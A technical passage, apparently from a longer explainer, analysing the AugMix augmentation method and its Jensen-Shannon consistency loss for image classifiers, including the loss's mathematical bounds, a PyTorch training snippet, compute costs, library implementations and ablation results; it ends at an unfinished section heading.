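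Wightman's code uses PyTorch's built-in KL function, with $\ln M$ as the input and each $p_i$ as the target. In many losses the target is a fixed label that needs no gradient. If a program also treated each $p_i$ as fixed, gradients would flow only through $M$, and the derivative would be −1/3 for every class. Softmax cancels any amount that is equal across classes, so the penalty would appear in the reported loss but would not train the network. *Consistency Regularization Can Improve Robustness to Label Noise* (2021) describes a custom KL function written to ensure that gradients pass through the target. Holding only $M$ fixed does no harm, because it changes the derivative only by a constant that softmax also cancels.

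### Constant answers and wrong answers

A network can bring the JSD to zero by giving the same probabilities for every image, without learning anything. The cross-entropy term penalizes this. With $K$ equally common classes, the best constant prediction is $1/K$ for each class, and its cross-entropy is $\ln K$, which is 2.30 on CIFAR-10 and 6.91 on ImageNet.

An informative network can still have a higher loss than a constant one. In the cat example the total loss was 0.92, whereas predicting (0.5, 0.5) for every image gives only 0.69. But the network can reach a lower loss than either by predicting (0.9, 0.1) for all three versions, which gives 0.105. Collapse would give the lowest loss only if the copies were too badly damaged for the network to recognise. On CIFAR-10, if a network predicted the originals perfectly, a constant prediction would have a lower loss only if the network's average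 JSD exceeded 2.30/12, or about 0.19.

The consistency term favours agreement with the average prediction, even when the average is wrong. If the network predicts (0.1, 0.9) for all three versions of the cat, the JSD is again zero, and only the cross-entropy of 2.30 penalises the mistake. Now suppose that it predicts (0.2, 0.8) for the original and the first copy, but correctly predicts (0.8, 0.2) for the second. The average is (0.4, 0.6), so the consistency term pulls the one correct prediction towards "dog", while cross-entropy pushes the original towards "cat". On a new image without a label, nothing corrects an error that the network makes on every version.

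The same caution applies to measurements of consistency. *Consistency Regularization Can Improve Robustness to Label Noise* measures consistency as the share of images for which the network predicts the same class before and after alteration. This measure doesn't use labels, so a network that predicts "dog" for every image would score 100%.

A consistency penalty can, however, help against wrong answers that change when the image is altered. Englesson and Azizpour (2021), in *Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence Loss for Learning with Noisy Labels*, trained networks on CIFAR-100 after replacing some of the labels with wrong ones. As the networks memorised the wrong labels, their predictions for altered versions of the same image agreed less often, and the drop was larger for wrongly labelled images than for correctly labelled ones. Memorised errors seem to depend on details that the alterations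 disturb. A systematic error, such as confusing two similar bird species under all conditions, would stay the same across altered versions.

### How large the penalty can become

Hendrycks and colleagues note that the JSD, unlike KL divergence, has an upper bound, which they give as the logarithm of the number of classes. *Fed-AugMix* (2024), an adaptation of the method, repeats this. The bound is correct, because the JSD is $H(M)$ minus a non-negative quantity and $H(M)$ cannot exceed $\ln K$, but it is loose for most datasets.

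A tighter upper bound follows from the definition of $M$. Each prediction makes up a third of the average, so $M(c)$ is at least $p_i(c)/3$ and the ratio $p_i(c)/M(c)$ is at most 3. Every KL divergence in the formula is then at most $\ln 3$, and so is their mean. Lin (1991), who defined the generalised JSD, gave the general rule that the limit for equally weighted distributions is the logarithm of their number. The information reading gives the same limit, since a drawn class can provide at most $\ln 3$ nats of information about which of three equally likely versions it came from.

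For AugMix the limit is therefore $\ln 3$, about 1.10, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The paper's limit would be 2.30, 4.61 and 6.91 respectively. A network reaches $\ln 3$ if it is certain of a different class for each of the three versions of an image. This is impossible with only two classes, because at least two of the three predictions must be the same. The maximum is then 0.637, below both $\ln 3$ and $\ln 2$. *DoubleMix* (2022), which uses a similar loss for text classification, gives the JSD's range as 0 to 1. That is correct for two equally weighted distributions measured in bits, but three can reach 1.58 bits.

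The penalty can still be large despite this limit. At $\lambda = 12$ it can reach 13.2, as much as the cross-entropy of a network that gives the correct class a probability of two in a million. Wightman's code keeps every value in $M$ above one ten-millionth, which a comment explains as a way to avoid an exploding KL divergence. In exact arithmetic the divergence can't explode, since the ratio never exceeds 3. The safeguard matters when the computer rounds all three probabilities of a class down to zero, because it would then have to take the logarithm of zero.

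### Earlier consistency losses

Rewarding agreement between predictions is an older idea than AugMix. *Learning with Pseudo-Ensembles* (Bachman, Alsharif and Precup, 2014) trained networks to keep their predictions stable under random internal disturbances such as dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units. In the variant closest to AugMix, the loss is the cross-entropy between the label and the undisturbed network's prediction, plus the KL divergence from that prediction to the prediction of a disturbed version, which is not compared with the label directly.

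Bachman and colleagues tested this on MNIST's handwritten digits. Ordinary dropout, which trains the disturbed networks on the labels, had an error of 1.05%, compared with 1.08% for the agreement penalty. Training the disturbed networks to agree with a prediction trained on the labels worked almost as well as training them on the labels directly, at least on this easy task. The researchers also noted that disturbing the input is a special case of disturbing the network, and that the penalty works on unlabelled images.

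Hendrycks and colleagues cite two further precursors. Stability training, from Zheng and colleagues (2016), applied the idea to distorted images. *Enhancing Audio Augmentation Methods with Consistency Learning* (2021) describes it as comparing class probabilities by KL divergence and features by straight-line distance, and leaving the distorted images out of the cross-entropy. Logit pairing, from Kannan and colleagues (2018), was developed for adversarial examples, which are images altered on purpose to fool a classifier. *Squared ℓ2 Norm as Consistency Loss for Leveraging Augmented Data* (2020) summarises its penalty as the squared distance between the logits for two versions of an image. AugMix kept the basic structure of these methods and contributed a symmetric comparison of three predictions, using copies far more varied than a single kind of noise would produce.

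### Other measures of disagreement

The next table compares the JSD with its main alternatives for a single copy. The prediction for the original is always (0.9, 0.1), and the first class is correct. The last column gives the cross-entropy if training treated the copy as an ordinary labelled image.

| Prediction for the copy | JSD | KL from original to copy | Squared distance | Cross-entropy of the copy |
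|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.3) | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.69 |
| (0.1, 0.9) | 0.37 | 1.76 | 1.28 | 2.30 |
| (0.001, 0.999) | 0.52 | 5.89 | 1.62 | 6.91 |

The growth from row to row matters more than the absolute sizes, which $\lambda$ can rescale. Between the last two rows, the KL divergence and the cross-entropy roughly triple, while the JSD and the squared distance level off. AugMix draws its alterations at random, so it will occasionally produce a copy that the network confidently misclassifies. With a one-way KL penalty, a few such copies could dominate a training step.

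The choice between KL divergence and JSD also depends on whether the original should act as the teacher. *DoubleMix* argues for a symmetric measure because it considers neither prediction to be the truth and so treats both equally, and it expects symmetry to make training more stable. This argument is weaker for AugMix, where the original is undamaged and its prediction is trained directly against the label. A one-way penalty that held the original's prediction fixed would change only the predictions on the copies, and would avoid the loss of confidence on the original in the cat example. But it would also leave the prediction on the original overconfident whenever the lower confidence on the copies was justified.

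Squared distance between probabilities is closer to the JSD than the formulas suggest. When the three predictions are nearly equal, a standard approximation of the logarithm gives

$$\mathrm{JSD} \approx \frac{1}{6}\sum_{i=1}^{3}\sum_c \frac{\big(p_i(c)-M(c)\big)^2}{M(c)}$$

For the cat example this comes to 0.063, close to the exact 0.068. The JSD thus behaves like a squared distance that weights each class in inverse proportion to its average probability. *On the Jensen–Shannon Divergence and the Variation Distance for Categorical Probability Distributions* (Corander, Remes and Koski) gives a related result that doesn't require nearly equal predictions. It bounds the JSD from above and below using the squared variation distance, which depends only on the absolute differences between probabilities. The square root of the JSD is also a true distance, a well-known fact that Akopyan (2025)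 uses as the starting point for work on a related divergence. If the original is close to each copy by this measure, the two copies can't be far from each other, which KL divergence doesn't guarantee.

Under the approximation, the JSD gives more weight to a change in probability when the class is unlikely. A change from 0.01 to 0.03 adds about 25 times as much to the JSD as a change from 0.49 to 0.51, although both add the same amount to the squared distance. This complicates the argument for the JSD in *Consisaug* (2024), a method for detecting polyps in endoscopy images, which is that squared distance treats all classes equally, whereas irrelevant classes with low probability should matter little. The argument does hold against logit pairing, because a distance between logits fully penalises a large change in the logit of a very unlikely class, even when the change has no visible effect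 on the probabilities.

*Robustness through Data Augmentation Loss Consistency* (2021) compares the loss values of the two versions instead of their predictions. This extends the idea to tasks where the right answer changes with the input, such as marking the position of an object, where shifting the image should shift the answer. In classification, this requirement is weaker than AugMix's, because the predictions (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) have the same loss when the first class is correct. The method also needs a label for every image.

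Hendrycks and colleagues report that two copies work better than one, and that a third adds little. Their ablations don't compare the JSD with a one-way KL divergence or a squared distance, so the case for using it depends more on its mathematical properties than on a measured advantage.

### Agreement or labels for the copies

A simpler way to use the altered copies is to give each one the original's label and train on it as usual. This might give the network more to learn from, because a label identifies the correct class while a consistency penalty only encourages matching predictions. Researchers disagree on whether to leave the labels out. *DoubleMix* excludes altered samples from the cross-entropy because their labels may be too noisy. *Enhancing Audio Augmentation Methods with Consistency Learning* reports that, in audio recognition, leaving out the altered copies' labels loses part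 of the benefit of augmentation.

The two approaches can also come from a single formula. Englesson and Azizpour treat the label as one more distribution in the JSD, alongside the predictions for several altered versions. With the label $e$ and three predictions, all weighted equally, the divergence splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(e,p_1,p_2,p_3) = \mathrm{JSD}_{\frac14,\frac34}(e,M) + \tfrac{3}{4}\,\mathrm{JSD}(p_1,p_2,p_3)$$

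The subscripts are the weights of $e$ and $M$. In the cat example, the total is 0.126, of which 0.075 comes from the distance between the label and the average prediction, and 0.051 from disagreement among the predictions. This loss compares the label with the average prediction for all versions, while AugMix compares it only with the prediction for the original. The label term also has an upper limit, unlike cross-entropy, so wrong labels have less influence. By changing the label's weight and rescaling, Englesson and Azizpour can move the loss for a single prediction anywhere between cross-entropy and mean absolute error, which tolerates wrong labels well but trains slowly.

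Yang, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficiency of Data Augmentation Consistency Regularization*, compared agreement and labelling directly. Their theory starts with linear regression, where the prediction is a weighted sum of $d$ input numbers and the network's task reduces to estimating the weights from $N$ noisy examples. Suppose that the alterations change the inputs in $d_{\text{aug}}$ independent directions but never change the right answer. A strict consistency penalty forces the model to ignore those directions, leaving only $d-d_{\text{aug}}$ weights to estimate. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, the expected errors are

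$$\text{consistency: } \frac{(d-d_{\text{aug}})\,\sigma^2}{N}, \qquad \text{labelled copies: } \frac{(d-d_{\text{aug}}+d')\,\sigma^2}{N}$$

where $d'$ lies between zero and $d_{\text{aug}}$ and depends on the alterations. In an example with 30 inputs, 50 training examples and a noise variance of 1, alterations in 20 directions give an error of 0.2 with consistency and between 0.2 and 0.6 with labelled copies. Labelling also discourages the model from using the altered directions, but it has to learn this from noisy data, whereas the penalty imposes it.

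The result assumes that the alterations don't change the right answer. If they do change it somewhat, Yang and colleagues find that consistency still has an advantage if its weight $\lambda$ is well chosen. As the training set grows, the error from consistency shrinks to zero, but training on labelled copies leaves a permanent error because the model keeps learning wrong answers from them. The analysis extends to two-layer networks and, under stronger assumptions, to deep classifiers, although there it compares bounds on the error instead of exact values.

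Yang and colleagues trained a small Wide ResNet on 10,000 CIFAR-100 images, with seven altered copies of each. Their consistency penalty was the distance between predictions, not the JSD. Training on the copies with labels gave 69.4% accuracy on the ordinary test set. Using the consistency penalty instead gave 70.6% at $\lambda = 5$ and 70.5% at $\lambda = 10$, but only about 68.6% at $\lambda = 1$ or $\lambda = 20$, so its advantage of roughly one point depended on tuning $\lambda$. With a single copy per image, the advantage grew to about two points (70.1% against 67.9%), in line with the prediction that consistency makes better use of a limited number of copies.

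They then varied how many random transformations they applied one after another, with $\lambda$ fixed at 10.

| Transformations in a row | Accuracy with labelled copies (%) | Accuracy with consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.56 | 70.66 |
| 2 | 69.32 | 70.65 |
| 5 | 69.97 | 70.01 |
| 10 | 69.66 | 68.95 |

The advantage disappeared at five transformations and reversed at ten. Yang and colleagues suspect that the longest sequences changed what some images showed, so that the penalty forced predictions to agree when they should have differed. This limits the claim that consistency tolerates harmful alterations better than labelling does, since the theory allows $\lambda$ to adapt and the experiment kept it fixed. AugMix's chains have at most three operations, and their output is mixed with the original image, which should keep most copies in the range where the penalty helps. However, this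 experiment used other operations and measured accuracy only on unaltered images.

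## Running AugMix in training code, and using its parts separately

A training program needs two changes to use AugMix. It must prepare three versions of each photograph and compute the loss from all three. After training, the network receives single, unaltered images as usual, so AugMix adds no computation when the classifier is used.

### One training step

Suppose each training step uses 256 photographs from ImageNet. The program crops and mirrors each photograph at random, then makes two altered copies of the result. Because Hendrycks and colleagues crop and mirror first, all three versions show the same part of the scene. If the program cropped each version separately, the consistency loss would compare predictions for different parts of the photograph, and one part might not contain the object.

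After normalising the images, the program joins them into a single batch of 768: the 256 originals, then the first copies, then the second copies, all in the same order. The network processes the whole batch and returns 1,000 logits for each image. The remaining work takes a few lines of PyTorch, condensed here from the loss code by Wightman:

```python
logits = model(torch.cat([orig, copy1, copy2]))   # 768 images
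z = logits.chunk(3)                               # 3 blocks of 256
loss = F.cross_entropy(z[0], labels)              # originals only
p = [F.softmax(block, dim=1) for block in z]
log_m = (sum(p) / 3).clamp(1e-7, 1).log()
jsd = sum(F.kl_div(log_m, q, reduction="batchmean") for q in p) / 3
loss = loss + 12 * jsd
optimizer.zero_grad()
loss.backward()
optimizer.step()
```

The labels apply only to the first block of logits, and `clamp` keeps the code from taking the logarithm of zero. The last two lines compute the gradients and update the weights once for all three versions together.

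The `batchmean` setting sums the divergence over the classes and averages it over the images, as the definition of the JSD requires. PyTorch's default setting also averages over the classes, which would make the penalty 1,000 times weaker on ImageNet without raising an error.

By default, Wightman's full version adds label smoothing, which is not in the AugMix paper's formula. It trains the network towards a probability of about 0.9 for the correct class instead of 1, and spreads the rest over all the classes.

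### What the extra images cost

With the consistency loss, each photograph requires three forward passes and three gradient calculations instead of one of each, and the intermediate results take up about three times as much memory. A graphics card that was already full can then hold only a third as many photographs per step. Calculating the JSD itself adds almost no computation, because it involves only the final probabilities.

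Hendrycks and colleagues also trained their AugMix networks on ImageNet for 180 passes through the training set, so the network processed 540 versions of each photograph. Ninety passes were common for a ResNet-50 at the time, and the paper's own tests of AugMix's settings used 90. The main AugMix run needed about six times as much computation in the network as an ordinary 90-pass run.

Making the copies takes additional time, usually on the main processor (CPU) while the graphics card (GPU) runs the network. Each copy needs six operations on average, so the two copies of each photograph need twelve. MosaicML found that the recommended settings made training take 1.1 to 10 times as long, depending on the hardware and the network. Those figures are for its Composer library, which makes only one copy of each image and leaves out the consistency loss.

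The range is so wide because the CPU prepares the next batch while the GPU works on the current one, and the slower of the two determines the training speed. Suppose the CPU takes 0.5 milliseconds to load and crop a photograph and 2 milliseconds to make each altered copy. Suppose also that the GPU takes 1 millisecond per image with a small network and 4 milliseconds with a large one.

| Training method | Small network: CPU / GPU time (ms) | Slowdown | Large network: CPU / GPU time (ms) | Slowdown |
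|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.5 / 1 | – | 0.5 / 4 | – |
| One altered copy, no consistency loss | 2.5 / 1 | 2.5 times | 2.5 / 4 | none |
| Full AugMix | 4.5 / 3 | 4.5 times | 4.5 / 12 | 3 times |

With the large network, the CPU finishes its work while the GPU is still busy, so making a single altered copy adds no training time, and full AugMix adds only the time needed to process the extra images. With the small network, the GPU has to wait for the CPU. MosaicML likewise expects AugMix to suit large networks better, and warns that adding more or longer chains slows the training of a ResNet-50 considerably.

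The AugMix paper claims "limited computational overhead" but reports no training times. The claim is fair compared with the two compute-heavy alternatives it discusses. AutoAugment needs a long search before training starts, and adversarial training, which looks for a damaging alteration of every image, tends to take about ten times as long as ordinary training. But tripling the network's computation is a large overhead compared with ordinary training. Google's training scripts have an option to switch off the consistency loss to save time.

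### Batch normalisation

Joining the three versions in one batch also affects the computation in networks with batch normalisation layers, which include ResNets and many other image networks. These layers keep the values of each feature in a steady range. During training, they subtract each feature's mean $\mu$ over the whole batch, divide by its standard deviation $\sigma$, and rescale the result with two learned numbers. They also keep running averages of $\mu$ and $\sigma$ for use after training, when images may arrive one at a time.

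In an AugMix batch, two thirds of the values come from altered copies. If a feature has mean $\mu_o$ and variance $\sigma_o^2$ on the originals, and $\mu_a$ and $\sigma_a^2$ on the copies, the layer uses

$$\mu = \frac{\mu_o + 2\mu_a}{3}, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{\sigma_o^2 + 2\sigma_a^2}{3} + \frac{2}{9}(\mu_o-\mu_a)^2$$

Mixing softens edges, so a feature that responds to sharp edges might have a mean of 1.0 on the originals and 0.7 on the copies, with a variance of 0.25 on both. The joint mean is then 0.8 and the joint variance 0.27. After normalisation, the feature averages about 0.38 on the originals and −0.19 on the copies, so the difference in sharpness is still available to later layers. If the program sent each version through the network in its own batch, both averages would be zero, and the same loss formula would be applied to different network outputs.

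The timm library offers a variant in which each normalisation layer has one set of statistics for the originals and another for each group of copies. After training, the network uses only the set from the originals. According to the release notes in *(Unofficial) PyTorch Image Models*, Wightman added the variant in January 2020 along with AugMix and the JSD loss, and took the idea from AdvProp, a method of training on adversarial images.

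With shared statistics, the network normalises clean photographs using statistics that come mostly from altered ones, which could reduce accuracy on clean images. Separate statistics avoid this, but foggy or blurred test images are then normalised with statistics from clean photographs only. The larger gains of AugMax, the variant that searches for difficult mixtures, also depended on a redesigned normalisation layer, so this choice may matter more than it appears to from the code.

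### The transform without the loss

Chain mixing and the consistency loss are easy to separate, because chain mixing works on images and the loss works on predictions. Torchvision and Composer supply only chain mixing. In PyTorch's documentation, AugMix is an image transform like cropping or mirroring, with settings for severity, the number and length of chains, and $\alpha$. It takes an image or a video and returns one altered copy, which the training program then uses as an ordinary labelled example.

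This transform therefore doesn't include the Jensen-Shannon consistency loss or provide the original as a separate training image. To implement the full method, the training program has to keep the cropped original, call the transform on it twice and add the loss.

MosaicML left out the Jensen-Shannon loss because it triples the number of images per update. Its documentation follows the AugMix paper in calling the remaining augmentation "AugmentAndMix", and reports only a small gain in ImageNet accuracy from it. By default, both libraries also include some operations that Hendrycks and colleagues excluded because they overlap with the test corruptions.

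The documentation wrongly describes $\alpha = 1$ as "performing no mixing with the original image". MosaicML's code does mix at this setting.

The Responsible AI Toolbox from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory supplies AugMix's transform and its consistency loss as independent functions. Users can give the transform their own list of operations and their own preprocessing, so it isn't limited to the nine operations of the original. The loss function, *rai_toolbox.losses.jensen_shannon_divergence*, accepts any number of predictions. A program could use it to compare predictions on five versions of an image, or on versions made without AugMix.

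### The loss without chain mixing

In timm, the option `--aug-splits 3` prepares an original and two copies, and `--jsd` turns on the consistency loss. A third option selects the method that alters the copies, and that method doesn't have to be AugMix. Hugging Face's *Scripts*, a guide to timm's training programs, documents a ResNet-50 trained with RandAugment altering the copies. RandAugment is a simplified relative of AutoAugment that applies randomly chosen operations at one common strength.

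This recipe distorted its copies much more than AugMix does. It set the strength around 9 on a scale of 10, whereas AugMix draws a level of at most 3, and it did not average the copies with the original. It also replaced a random rectangle with noise in 60% of the copies, but never in the originals. Training used separate batch normalisation statistics and ran for 200 passes through ImageNet on two older graphics cards. Each card handled 64 photographs per step, or 192 images with the copies.

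The network reached 79.04% accuracy on the ordinary ImageNet test set, compared with 78.99% for an earlier timm run with AugMix. The difference is 25 images out of 50,000, and the guide calls it statistically insignificant. Chain mixing is evidently not necessary for good clean accuracy with this loss, at least for this network and training recipe.

The guide also reports that the RandAugment network did better on ImageNetV2, a newly collected test set, and on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings, but it gives no figures. The run changed the augmentation, the batch normalisation and the use of random rectangles together, so any of them could explain an improvement. The guide doesn't report results for the same RandAugment recipe without the consistency loss, so the contribution of the loss is unknown.

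Both timm networks are about 1.4 percentage points more accurate on clean images than the original paper's AugMix network, which had an error of 22.4%. One of the timm networks was also trained with AugMix, so the difference probably comes from the rest of the training recipe.

### Adversarial images in medical scans

A later use of the consistency loss replaces one of the two copies with an adversarial image. Hospital classifiers may receive scans from unfamiliar equipment, and researchers also worry about deliberate tampering. In *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025) tried to protect against both with RTDA, which modifies the earlier RobustAugMix method by moving the label from the original image to the adversarial one.

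| Method | Images trained on the label | Predictions compared by the JSD |
|---|---|---|
| AugMix | original | original, copy, copy |
| RobustAugMix | original | original, copy, adversarial image |
| RTDA | adversarial image | original, copy, adversarial image |
| DataAug | original and copy | none |

The program finds the adversarial image by changing the original's pixels in seven small steps, each in the direction that most increases the loss. A limit on the total change keeps the result close to the original. Every step needs a forward pass and a gradient calculation, so RTDA needs about ten of each per scan, compared with three for AugMix.

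Martínez-Martínez and colleagues compared seven training methods on three sets of scans, and trained five networks for each method and set:

- 6,432 chest X-rays, showing COVID-19, pneumonia or neither
- 9,173 mammograms, classified by whether they show breast cancer
- 3,119 frames from 195 ultrasound videos of the lungs, with the same three classes as the X-rays

They tested the networks on adversarial images and on scans with altered contrast. For the scans they used the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the true outcomes, so lower is better.

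Unlike the tests in the AugMix paper, the contrast test used the same kind of change that the methods with altered copies had trained on. A good score therefore shows that a network learned to cope with a known change, but is little evidence about unforeseen ones. The copies also seem to have been plain high-contrast versions of the scans, although the paper's method section describes AugMix's chains. If so, the experiment used AugMix's loss without its mixing.

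On the X-rays, ordinary adversarial training was 3 to 5 percentage points more accurate than RTDA under strong attacks. But RTDA was the only method that combined good resistance to attacks with a low Brier score on both normal and high-contrast scans. On the mammograms, RTDA resisted attacks better than every other method until the attacks became very strong, when its accuracy on this two-class task fell below 40%.

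The mammogram results can also be used to compare the consistency loss with ordinary labels. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues expected AugMix to match DataAug on high-contrast scans, because AugMix saw two high-contrast copies of each scan and DataAug saw only one. DataAug did better, and was the only method to beat RTDA on these scans. It trains the model to predict the label directly from the altered copy, which could explain its advantage when the alteration is known in advance and doesn't change the diagnosis.

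On the ultrasound frames, the researchers added a low-contrast copy, so the JSD compared four predictions. RTDA stayed above 70% accuracy under the strongest attack, where RobustAugMix fell to around 30%, but it never beat ordinary adversarial training and lost some accuracy on unaltered frames. AugMix and RobustAugMix handled the contrast changes better. The accuracies may be too high, because the paper doesn't specify whether frames from one video could appear in both the training and test sets, and neighbouring frames look very similar.

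## What each part contributes: random variety, mixing and the consistency loss

AugMix combines random variety in the alterations, mixing of several chains, and a consistency loss. Any one of these might account for most of the benefit, so Hendrycks and colleagues ran an ablation, training the same network several times with different parts of the method left out.

### The ablation on CIFAR

The researchers trained a Wide ResNet 40-2, which has 40 layers of twice the standard width, for 100 passes through CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Two of the comparison methods use AutoAugment's operations without mixing. AutoAugment* applies the combinations found by AutoAugment's search, while Random AutoAugment* draws combinations and their strengths at random for each image. The asterisk means the researchers removed the operations that overlap with the test corruptions.

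| Training method | CIFAR-10-C error (%) | CIFAR-100-C error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard cropping and mirroring | 26.9 | 53.3 |
| AutoAugment* | 23.9 | 49.6 |
| Random AutoAugment* | 17.0 | 43.6 |
| Random AutoAugment* with the consistency loss | 14.7 | 40.8 |
| Mixing without the consistency loss | 13.1 | 39.8 |
| Full AugMix | 11.2 | 35.9 |

Random variety contributes the most. Switching from standard training to Random AutoAugment* lowers error by 9.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10-C and 9.7 on CIFAR-100-C, which is 63% and 56% of the total improvement.

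The operations explain only part of that step. AutoAugment* draws on the same family of operations but saves just 3.0 and 3.7 points, while combining them at random saves another 6.9 and 6.0. A method without any search therefore did much better than one that needed a compute-heavy search. This is less surprising given that AutoAugment's search selected for accuracy on clean images, not corrupted ones.

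### Mixing and the loss as a two-by-two experiment

The last four rows of the table all use random variety. They cover mixing alone, the consistency loss alone, both, and neither, so the value of each can be estimated twice, with and without the other.

| Part added | Points saved on CIFAR-10-C | Points saved on CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency loss, without mixing | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| Consistency loss, with mixing | 1.9 | 3.9 |
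| Mixing, without the loss | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Mixing, with the loss | 3.5 | 4.9 |

Mixing reduces error more than the consistency loss does on both datasets, but using both works better than using either alone. On CIFAR-10-C their gains overlap slightly, so together they reduce error by 5.8 points, less than the 6.2 points their separate gains add up to. On CIFAR-100-C they reinforce each other, and the combined reduction of 7.7 points exceeds the 6.6-point sum.

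On CIFAR-10-C, the gains from mixing and the consistency loss overlap when measured in percentage points, but a method that removes a fixed share of the errors will gain fewer points when fewer errors remain. Measured as a share of the remaining errors, the two parts look independent. The loss removes 13.5% without mixing and 14.5% with it, while mixing removes 23% without the loss and 24% with it. On CIFAR-100-C, the two parts reinforce each other by this measure too, since the loss removes 6% of the errors without mixing and 10% with it.

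"Mixing" in the table covers two averaging steps, one over the three chains and one with the original image, and the ablation adds both at once. Testing a single chain blended with the original would have separated the two steps. Averaging with the original makes each alteration about half as strong, so some of the gain might come from weaker alterations. The paper also doesn't specify how strong the alterations in Random AutoAugment* were or how many operations each image received.

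### Repeated runs and other networks

The ablation gives one figure for each setting, with no measure of variation between runs. Runs of the same method differ because each starts from different random weights and trains on different random images. Later researchers repeated the full method several times, which gives a rough idea of this variation.

*On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) reports results for ten AugMix networks trained on CIFAR-10. *NoisyMix* (Erichson, Lim and colleagues, 2022) proposes adding noise to the training images and to the network's features, and uses five AugMix networks for each of two designs as baselines. *PRIME* (Modas, Rade and colleagues, 2021) proposes a different set of random alterations and also reports AugMix baselines. The table converts accuracies into error rates. Brackets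 show the best and worst runs, and ± shows the standard deviation.

| Source | Network | Runs | CIFAR-10-C error (%) | CIFAR-100-C error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Wide ResNet 40-2 | not stated | 11.2 | 35.9 |
| Mintun and colleagues | Wide ResNet 40-2 | 10 | 11.1 ± 0.2 | – |
| Wang and colleagues | Wide ResNet 40-2 | 3 | 11.0 ± 0.03 | 35.4 ± 0.04 |
| Erichson and colleagues | Wide ResNet 28-2 | 5 | 9.8 (9.3–10.3) | 33.3 (32.8–34.1) |
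| Erichson and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 5 | 11.2 (10.7–11.9) | 35.4 (35.2–35.6) |
| Modas and colleagues | ResNet-18 | not stated | 11.4 | 35.1 |
| Wang and colleagues | ResNet-18 | not stated | 10.5 | 37.3 |

The published result for the full method holds up well. The individual contributions of mixing and the consistency loss also look too large to be due to chance. The smallest gain on CIFAR-10-C is 1.9 points. If single runs vary by 0.2 points, the difference between two runs varies by about 0.3.

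The interaction between the two parts is less certain. Estimating it takes four runs, so its standard deviation is twice that of a single run. On CIFAR-10-C this is 0.4 points, exactly the size of the overlap. On CIFAR-100-C, the five Wide ResNets from Erichson and colleagues suggest a standard deviation of a little over half a point for a single run and about 1.1 points for the interaction, which is also the size of the measured effect. The three runs by Wang and colleagues varied much less, so the reinforcement may be real, but the evidence is too weak to base a theory on.

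Results can differ more between laboratories than between runs. The three groups all trained ResNet-18 with AugMix, yet their results on CIFAR-100-C span 2.2 points. That spread equals most of the gain from the consistency loss without mixing, so a fair ablation has to come from one group using one training setup.

Erichson and colleagues made such a comparison for half of the two-by-two design. They trained a Wide ResNet 28-2 on CIFAR-100, first in the standard way, then with AugMix's mixed images, and then with both the mixed images and the consistency loss.

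| Training method | Clean error (%) | CIFAR-100-C error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 21.0 | 52.6 |
| Mixed images, without the loss | 20.9 | 36.0 |
| Mixed images and the loss | 19.5 | 33.1 |

As in the original ablation, the mixed images contribute more than the consistency loss. The mixed images reduce error by 16.6 points, compared with 13.5 in the AugMix paper, and the loss reduces it by another 2.9, compared with 3.9. The experiment has no run with unmixed chains, so its results don't show how much of the 16.6 points comes from variety and how much from mixing.

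The two groups therefore agree that most of the benefit on CIFAR-100-C comes from the augmented images, and that the loss is a useful addition. Someone without the compute to process three images per photograph could drop the loss and still get about 80 to 85% of the improvement.

### ImageNet gives a different picture

Random variety alone accounts for 37% of the improvement on ImageNet, compared with 63% on CIFAR-10-C. Hendrycks and colleagues report an ImageNet mCE of 80.6 for a standard ResNet-50, 76.1 with Random AutoAugment* and 68.4 with full AugMix, so variety provides 4.5 points of the 12.2-point reduction.

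Even the ranking of the two AutoAugment variants reverses. AutoAugment* reaches 72.7, 3.4 points better than random combinations of the same operations. About a third of that gap comes from pixelation, a corruption on which AutoAugment* does unusually well. Still, random combinations beat searched ones only in the CIFAR tests.

The remaining 7.7 points between Random AutoAugment* and AugMix come from mixing and the loss together, and possibly from longer training. The AugMix paper doesn't test every combination of mixing and the loss on ImageNet, so it doesn't show how much each contributes. AutoAugment* and AugMix trained for 180 passes through the data, but the paper doesn't give a separate figure for Random AutoAugment*. If that network trained for only 90, training length may explain some of the gap.

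Later comparisons add no evidence about the separate parts. In *PRIME*, Modas and colleagues leave the consistency loss out of their own method on ImageNet to save computation, but the AugMix network they compare it with uses the loss. Both that network and the AugMix network in *NoisyMix* are existing models that the researchers tested without retraining.

Wang and colleagues trained AugMix on ImageNet themselves, using the smaller ResNet-18 and 90 passes through the data. Full AugMix lowered the network's mCE from 87.5 to 83.1. This 4.4-point improvement is about a third of ResNet-50's, so proportions measured on one network may not apply to another. Either the shorter training or the smaller network could explain the difference.

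ImageNet-P, which tests whether predictions change between neighbouring frames, provides some indirect evidence about the role of the loss. Random AutoAugment* lowers the mean flip rate only from 57.2 to 52.2, while AugMix lowers it to 37.4. Three quarters of AugMix's improvement therefore comes from mixing, the loss or both. The loss is the natural candidate because it directly rewards stable predictions, but the experiment can't confirm this.

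### The loss and accuracy on clean images

The parts also seem to differ in their effect on clean images. In the CIFAR-100 ablation by Erichson and colleagues, the mixed images alone lowered the clean error by only 0.1 points, and adding the consistency loss lowered it by another 1.4 points.

A similar contrast appears on ImageNet, though across two very different training setups. In the original paper, full AugMix lowered the clean error of a ResNet-50 by 1.5 points, from 23.9% to 22.4%. MosaicML used the mixed images without the loss and gained about 0.5 points. MosaicML's augmentation operations overlapped with the corruptions in ImageNet-C, so the company couldn't fairly test the same network on that benchmark.

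The missing point may not be due to the loss, because the two ResNet-50 results also differ in their operations and training programs, and AugMix doesn't always help on clean images. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, Erichson and colleagues found that the full method raised the clean error slightly, from 22.3% to 23.0%.

### Why mixing helps

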